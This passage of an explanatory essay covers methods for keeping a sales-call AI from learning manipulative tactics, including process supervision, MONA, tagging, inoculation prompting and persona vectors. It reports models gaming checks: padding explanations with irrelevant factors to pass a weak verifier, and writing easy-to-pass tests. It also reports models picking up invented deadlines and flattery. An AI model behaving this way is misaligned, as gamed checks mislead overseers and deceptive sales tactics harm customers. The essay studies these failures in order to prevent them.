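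For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues then collected about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

A sale won by a lie is like a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Checking the reasoning improves results in mathematics because sound steps lead to right answers, but screening out lies may not improve sales, because a lie may be what persuades the buyer.

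The checks also have to be good. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained with an exact check of its explanations improved from 0.73 to 0.87 on problems it had not seen. A weaker check tested only whether the cited factors were enough to settle the answer. The model learned to cite eight factors when three were relevant, which satisfied the check without explaining anything. Rewarding only the final outcome taught the model almost nothing, since 137 of 150 training steps provided no signal.

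Process-based filtering still keeps only conversations that ended in a sale, so a tactic that helps make sales keeps its advantage if the reviewer misses it. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that advantage by training the model only on an overseer's rating of how good each action looks for the long run. Later outcomes don't affect the rating, so training gives the model no incentive to set up a trick that works only several steps later.

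The researchers tested MONA in three small environments. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA did not.

A firm could apply the same idea to recorded calls by keeping every turn that a reviewer approves, whether or not the customer bought. The lift then drops out of the formula, and the odds change in each round by a factor of only

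$$\frac{m}{1 - f}$$

For the subtle deadline, the factor is 0.84 instead of 1.26, so after ten rounds the deadline would appear in about 0.5% of calls instead of 21%. The factor is below 1 whenever the reviewer flags tainted calls more often than clean ones, even slightly. If the reviewer likes flattery and passes it more often than plain speech, it would still spread.

The drawback of this protection is that the firm ignores what customers respond to. A well-judged question might lead to twice as many sales as an ordinary one, but the model learns to prefer it only if the reviewer already knows it is better. MONA has the same limitation, because it can't discover good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good.

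### Using the bad examples

Tagging keeps the good turns in a call that also has bad ones. Like the return-conditioned learning described earlier, it trains the model on every call with a label, then prompts it with the label for good calls. Here the label is "meets the standard" or "breaks the standard" instead of the sales result. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such labels for toxic text, leaked personal details and badly formatted code. The method cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten, and none of the alternatives they tried, including filtering, beat it on both unwanted output and general ability.

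Tagging doesn't correct the reviewer's mistakes. The calls tagged as clean are the same ones a filter would have kept, so a model that fit them perfectly would still use the false deadline in 7.3% of its calls. Tagging also leaves the model able to use the false deadline on demand, since someone could prompt it with the other tag.

Inoculation prompting is similar to tagging but uses an instruction instead of a label. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, such as "pressure the customer with invented deadlines if it helps", and leaves it out when the model is in use. The instruction accounts for the lies in the data, so training does less to make lying the model's default behaviour.

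*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found in four settings that the technique reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the desired skills. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also gave better protection. In reinforcement learning, describing reward hacking as acceptable has prevented it from leading to wider misbehaviour, even when the model still learned to hack.

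The coding experiment removed the instruction to cheat before training. In later work, Azarbal describes a remedy that does the reverse, in which the model writes its answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then trains on them under prompts that tolerate it.

A sales firm could try inoculation with little effort, since it doesn't need to find every manipulative call. But it needs to know which tactics to name, and a vague instruction may not cover a tactic nobody has noticed. The model may also become more likely to lie when a user or manager asks it to.

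Persona vectors could help to find what reviewers overlook. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, prompted a model to give answers with and without a trait, such as sycophancy, and averaged its internal activity over each group. The difference between the averages is a direction $v$ that represents the trait. To predict what a set of training examples will do, they compared each recorded reply $y_i$ with the reply $y_i'$ that the model would have given anyway:

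$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\right] \cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the model's average internal activity over a reply, and $v$ has length 1. A high value means the recorded replies show more of the trait than the model's own replies do, so training on them should increase the trait in the model. In tests on real chat data, a language model first removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. The measure still flagged remaining examples that increased it.

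The researchers also tried adding the vector to the model's activity during training and removing it afterwards. This works much like inoculation, because the model no longer has to change to fit the bad examples. The method limited the unwanted change with little loss of general ability.

"Persona Vectors" covers evil intent, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts, so a firm would have to build and test its own vector for false urgency or guilt. It would also have to generate the model's own reply for every recorded turn, or 66,000 replies for the 2,200 successful calls at thirty turns each. That is a modest computing job. Checking what the vector measures is harder, because a vector that separates hurried sellers from patient ones may also flag an honest seller who mentions a real deadline.
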